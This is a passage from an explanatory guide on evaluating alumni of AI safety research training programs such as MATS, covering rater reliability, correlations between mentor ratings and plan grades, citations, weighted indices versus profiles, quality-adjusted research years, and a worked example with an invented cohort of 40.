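The evaluator now asks everyone to nominate the better of their two pieces, and draws 30 nominations at random from each group. On average, 24 of the open group's nominations are public and 6 are private, while the closed group has 9 public and 21 private. Reviewers get access to two thirds of the private ones, so they can score 28 pieces from the open group and 23 from the closed group.

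| Measure | Open group | Closed group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 80 | 30 |
| People with at least one paper | 96% | 51% |
| Nominations that reviewers could score | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Expected average score | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Expected average if the rest count as zero | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The false gap disappears. Both averages are above 6 because people nominated the better of their two pieces, and the higher of two scores drawn from this bell curve averages about 0.56 points above the mean. If alumni couldn't tell which piece was better, both averages would be 6, and there would still be no gap.

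The comparison isn't very precise, though. If two raters score each piece and a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. If each rater spends four hours on each of the 18 private pieces, reading them would take 144 hours in total.

The seven pieces in the closed group that nobody could read add further uncertainty. If they averaged 5, the group's true average would be 6.2, and if they averaged 8, it would be 6.9. If the evaluator recorded them as zeros, the group would get 5.0, well below the true average in either case.

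## Combining the signals into a judgment

By this stage an evaluator has mentor ratings, panel scores, citations and evidence that others have used the work, all for the same people. It's worth checking whether these signals agree before combining them. If mentors and the panel rank people similarly, each makes the other more believable and a combined score is reasonable. If the two rankings are unrelated, either the signals are mostly noise or they measure different things, and these two problems have different remedies.

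### Plan grades, mentor ratings and publications

MATS has made one such check by calculating the rank correlation of fellows' research-plan grades with mentors' average ratings and with whether the fellow had published. For a correlation *r* among *n* people, an approximate 95% interval runs from tanh(*z* − 1.96/√(*n* − 3)) to tanh(*z* + 1.96/√(*n* − 3)), where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor rating | 95% interval | Plan grade and having published | 95% interval |
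| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 | −0.17 to 0.25 |

Plan grades probably agree with mentors a little, and there's no good evidence that the agreement is declining. Pooling all three cohorts gives a correlation of 0.13, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.25. MATS pointed out that agreement fell from one cohort to the next, and that the newest and most ambitious grading scheme agreed with mentors least. But the intervals for all three cohorts include every value from 0.00 to 0.27. If the true correlation had been the same throughout, a gap as large as the one between 7.0 and 9.0 would appear more than a quarter of the time, and the three correlations would come out in falling order about one time in six.

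For publications, the pooled correlation is 0.02, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.15. MATS called these correlations "modest but generally positive", which overstates them. They are low partly because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go. Only 12 of the 87 people in cohort 9.0 had published, so even if those 12 had written the 12 best plans, the correlation would have been 0.60 instead of 1.

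### Noise or different qualities

Random error in either signal pulls a correlation toward zero. If two signals have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, and their errors are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

If mentor ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and plan grades 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.23, the correlation MATS found in cohort 7.0. A true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.08. With 85 people, the margin of error is about 0.2, so a single cohort isn't enough to distinguish a strong relationship from a weak one.

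The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Dividing the pooled 0.13 by √0.15 gives about 0.33, and dividing the ends of its interval gives a range from 0 to about 0.64. On these assumptions, plan graders and mentors might be judging nearly unrelated things, or they might largely agree about who is good.

MATS suggested that the low correlation between the plans' grades and mentors' assessments could come from noise or from the signals measuring different things. A writer can make an excellent case in a plan for reducing risk without showing that they can run an experiment. MATS could separate these explanations with little effort by having a second reviewer regrade one cohort's plans. If the two reviewers agreed closely, noise in the grades couldn't explain the low correlation. If they hardly agreed, the grades would be too noisy to show much about what mentors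 value.

MATS recommends treating mentor ratings as more reliable than plan grades. That may be right, but the low correlation between the two can't show it, because the correlation would be just as low if the plan grades were accurate and the mentor ratings were not.

The evidence on reviews and citations is better because the samples are large enough to rule out chance. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared the two for 15,002 accepted machine learning papers and found a correlation of 0.19. It was about 0.15 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and about 0.09 at NeurIPS. They suspected that some fields attract more citations, but when they split the 2023 ICLR papers by field, the correlation got stronger in some fields and vanished in others.

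Noise in the reviews explains only part of the weak correlation between review scores and citations. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch et al., 2025) reports a correlation of 0.36 between pairs of reviewers at ICLR 2023, where papers had 3.8 reviews on average. That makes the average score's reliability about 0.68. Correcting for this noise raises that year's correlation with citations from 0.17 to only 0.20. The true figure is probably a bit higher, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores. Unless citations are mostly luck, reviewers and citing authors must be responding to different things.

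If signals differ only because of random error, the gap between their averages should shrink as the group gets larger. Italy's research assessment allows a test of this, because it sent a random sample of papers to two reviewers each, who scored them from 3 to 30. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, used citations to predict the first reviewer's score for 4,560 of these papers. The predictions were typically off by about 3 points, and so were the second reviewer's scores. When scores were averaged by university, the gaps were generally smaller, and in most fields citations still did about as well as the second reviewer. But in physics the typical gap was 1.0 point between the two sets of reviewers and 1.9 points between reviewers and citations, so some of the disagreement between reviewers and citations there seems to be more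 than random error.

Low agreement between two signals for one person means little, but low agreement across several hundred people suggests that the signals measure different qualities. Few training programs have complete data on that many alumni, so an evaluator should assume that low agreement comes partly from noisy ratings and partly from the signals measuring different qualities. That means using more raters and keeping the signals separate.

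### When a few people matter most

The ML4Good commenter claims that the top three people in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, which would mean those three average more than four times the impact of the others. Another commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit wondered whether one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the impact. Neither commenter measured this, but if they are even partly right, cohort averages will be very unstable.

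Suppose one alumnus in twenty does research worth 20 units to the field, and everyone else does research worth 1. The top alumni then produce slightly more than half of the total. A cohort of 40 will contain two of them on average, but 13% of cohorts will have none and 14% will have four or more. A cohort with none averages 1.0 unit per person, and a cohort with four averages 2.9. A program could therefore look nearly three times better one year than the next, even with the same admissions process and mentors.

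Suppose a second program is twice as good at producing such people, so that one alumnus in ten is worth 20 units. An evaluator would need about 430 alumni from each program to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it were obvious which alumni these were. MATS, one of the largest programs, has 631 alumni in total.

Scores on a ten-point scale are much more stable because nobody can score above 10, but that cap also hides the difference that matters most here. Someone whose research is worth twenty times as much as a colleague's might score 9 to the colleague's 6. The evaluator should report the average and then look separately at the best few pieces of work, with extra raters.

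An evaluator who follows up only the ten people with the highest mentor ratings will probably miss some of the cohort's best researchers, so it's better to look at everyone's best piece. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes how a senior researcher looked back at 60 first impressions and found that the people who had seemed most promising usually stayed at that level or slipped slightly. Those with low initial scores varied more and tended to rise. Noisy scores produce this pattern because some people at the top of any list are there by luck.

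### An index, a profile or a panel

A weighted index combines the signals into one number. The evaluator puts the signals on the same scale, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. This is quick and makes the weights public, but somebody has to choose them.

MATS's score for applicants to its empirical track weights research skills at 0.50, technical execution at 0.35 and soft skills at 0.15. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that the program chose these weights by judgment, and then looks for the weights that would best predict which applicants got ranked. An admissions score can be tested this way because there is a later decision to predict. An index of research quality has no comparable outcome to fit its weights to, because an evaluator who could observe research quality directly wouldn't need the index.

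The choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose the expert panel gives Ruth an 8 and Declan a 4, while citations, converted to the same scale, give Ruth a 4 and Declan an 8. With equal weights, they both get an index of 6. Ruth leads if the panel has more than half the weight, and Declan leads if it has less. Somebody who scores 6 on both signals also gets an index of 6, but an evaluator should be much less confident about Ruth and Declan, whose signals disagree.

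An index can also count one opinion several times. MATS mentors give four separate scores, but these mostly move together, partly because of the halo effect. If the index includes all four alongside one panel score and one citation score, four of its six scores come from the mentor.

An index works well when the signals measure the same quality and have independent errors. For example, averaging a mentor rating and a panel score that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a combined reliability of 0.67. An index also works for combining raters within a panel, where the data can set the weights. Zahorodnii and colleagues studied a neuroscience conference where 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts, with about nine reviews per abstract. They gave more weight to reviewers whose scores for other abstracts had been close to the group's average, which cut the squared error in predicting an abstract's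 average score by about 16%. However, this method treats the majority as correct, so a reviewer who alone spots a fatal flaw loses influence.

They also found that people whose own abstracts scored well were no better at reviewing than anyone else. So a program that chooses the most successful researchers for its review panel may not be getting the best reviewers.

A profile lists the signals side by side without combining them. Ruth's would show a strong panel score, few citations and two companies using her tests. Readers can see where the signals conflict and apply their own weights. A program might put whichever signal looks best at the top of its website, so the evaluator should fix the order and wording of the profile before collecting the data.

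The third option is to give a panel the whole file. Panelists can notice details that a formula would leave out, such as the fact that six of Declan's citations report a failed replication. They can also defer to a famous mentor's praise or assume that a highly cited paper is sound. To limit this, the panel should score the work before seeing the rest of the file, then record any change to the score and the reason for it. If most scores move toward the mentor's rating, the final scores are not independent evidence that the mentor was right.

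A profile is usually the best choice for a cohort. The full-file panel takes too long to use on everyone, but it is worth the time for the few people whose signals conflict badly or whose work might be outstanding. An index is mainly useful for sorting a long list of alumni before anyone reads their work.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published models of how much research different programs produce for their cost, using a single number that accounts for quality. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity. The work is done now instead of later, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool).

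Other work counts for more or less than this. For each person, the model multiplies the following factors and adds up the product over a 60-year career:

research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. A program's benefit is the difference between the weighted total of research with it and without it.

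Weighting research hours by quality has an advantage over counting placements, since an hour of excellent research can be worth more than an hour of ordinary research. But the quality figures are mostly guesses. The model gives participants in the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students, an average ability of 1.1, and participants in an undergraduate safety course 0.9. The analysis describes most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses, adjusted for consistency and for differences of opinion between the center's staff and people who run programs. One reader asked how the ability figures were chosen.

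The difficulty is clearest in the model's comparison baselines. In one, a funder pays a talented scientist $500,000 to work for a year on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in an AI model). The scientist has ten times average ability and the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year is worth 100 quality-adjusted years before discounting and 84 after.

Another reader found every ability value set to one in the published code and asked where the factor of ten came from. Nobody had replied by August 2026. The published 84 makes sense only if the model did apply the factor somewhere, so it may just be stored elsewhere. But whether ten is the right number matters a great deal.

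| Option | Quality-adjusted years per $1 million | If the baseline researchers had average ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 340 |
| Fund a scientist for one year | 170 | 17 |
| University student group | 140 | 140 |
| Fund a PhD student for five years | 35 | 3.5 |
| Undergraduate safety course | 19 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Funding the scientist directly is slightly better than running a student group if the factor of ten is applied. Without it, the student group is eight times better, and the undergraduate course is also better than funding the scientist. The choice of whether to apply the factor was not based on any measurement of research. Relevance matters even more. According to the analysis, switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change the estimate of a program's final impact by a factor of a thousand.

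Measured signals could replace some of these guesses, but a panel score of 8 doesn't mean that someone's research is worth twice as much as research that scores 4. The evaluator would have to ask raters about relative value directly, for example how many months of an average alumnus's work they would give up for one month of this person's. Their answers would vary enormously, and the result should include that variation. Until someone collects such answers, quality-adjusted years are best for finding out which assumptions a decision depends on, and the ability figures shouldn't count as evidence about alumni.

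### When to measure

Different signals become available at different times, so the evaluator needs a schedule.

| Time after the program | What to collect | What it can inform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last week | Confidential mentor ratings, with the date | Quick changes to mentoring and support |
| About one year | Everyone's best piece of work, scored by a panel, and employer ratings | Whether the cohort's research is good |
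| Three years | Citations and uptake | Whether others found the research useful, and whether the early signals were right |

At one year, most people who do research will have finished something the panel can judge without waiting for citations. Three years gives alumni two years to publish and each paper from those two years at least another year to gather citations.

By the time a cohort's three-year results come in, a program that runs two cohorts a year will have finished about six more. The results are too late to change how that cohort was run, so their main use is to show how far to trust the early signals, by comparing mentor ratings from the last week with what happened later. This comparison needs about 190 people, or five cohorts of 40, to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.2. MATS also warns against reading too much into findings from a single cohort.

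### A cohort of 40 from start to finish

The following cohort is invented, but its size and publication rate are realistic. The evaluator cares most about soundness and has set the rules in advance.

In the last week, mentors rate 38 of the 40 participants, with an average of 7.4 out of 10. This average is weak evidence of research quality by itself, because mentors rate generously and there is no comparison group.

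After a year, the evaluator asks all 40 alumni for their best piece of work. Thirty name something public, and four name private work that a reviewer is allowed to read. Three do research that nobody can confirm, and three have done none. The evaluator also asks 30 people with similar experience who didn't attend the program for their best piece, then removes the names and mixes the two sets together.

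The budget covers 160 ratings. Two raters score each of the 64 pieces for soundness, which uses 128. The alumni's pieces average 6.2 and the comparison group's average 5.6.

To judge that gap of 0.6 points, suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and that a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, as in the panel example. A rater's error then has a variance of 4, so each piece's average score has a variance of 1 + 4/2, or 3. The standard error of the gap is:

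√(3/34 + 3/30) = 0.43

The 95% margin is therefore 0.85, so the alumni's work could be anywhere from 0.25 points worse to 1.45 points better than the comparison group's. The three people whose work nobody could see make little difference. The alumni average would be 6.1 if their work averaged 5, and 6.3 if their work averaged 8.

The evaluator uses the remaining 32 ratings on the four highest-scoring alumni pieces, sending each to eight new raters. These four averaged 9.0 in the first round. The new raters give them 8.6, 7.2, 6.7 and 5.9, an average of 7.1. A drop is expected because the evaluator picked these pieces for their high scores, which were partly luck with only two raters each. The piece with 8.6 still stands out. The average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.67, so a cautious estimate of its quality is 6.2 + 0.67 × (8.6 − 6.2), or 7.8, give or take about 1.1.

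Next, the evaluator checks whether the signals agree. Among the 33 people with both a mentor rating and a first-round panel score, the correlation is 0.25, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.55. The combined score from two raters has a reliability of 0.33, so if mentor ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.24. We would therefore expect this result if mentors and raters mostly agreed, but it is also compatible with no agreement.

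At three years, the evaluator finds that 26 of the 40 alumni (65%) published at least one paper in the first two years, about the same share as in MATS cohort 5. Their 50 distinct papers received 600 citations within a year of publication, 310 of them to a single paper. The mean was 12 citations per paper and the median was 4.

That paper is the one the eight new raters gave 5.9. The evaluator reads a sample of the citing passages and finds that most use the paper's dataset but not its experiment. The paper is useful, but its main claim isn't especially well supported. An index would have averaged these two facts into one fairly good score.

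Nine of the 34 pieces the panel scored have been used beyond a passing citation. Six of these were in the top half of the panel's first-round scores and three were in the bottom half. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 44% of the time, so it hardly confirms the scores. But two independent groups each reproduced the main result of the piece that scored 8.6 and then built on it.

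The evaluator can report that the alumni's best work was probably at least as sound as that of similar researchers, with an estimated advantage of 0.6 points and a 95% interval from −0.25 to 1.45. About a quarter of the pieces had traceable use after three years. One piece was very good according to both the panel and its users, and another produced a widely used dataset. The evaluator could not assess three people's research, and three others did none. The data don't support ranking the other alumni, and the comparison doesn't show whether the program caused the advantage.

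If the evaluator repeated this for two more cohorts, each with its own comparison group, and found the same gap each time, the pooled margin would shrink to about 0.5, giving an interval from 0.1 to 1.1. That would be reasonable evidence that the program's alumni do sounder research than similar people who didn't attend.
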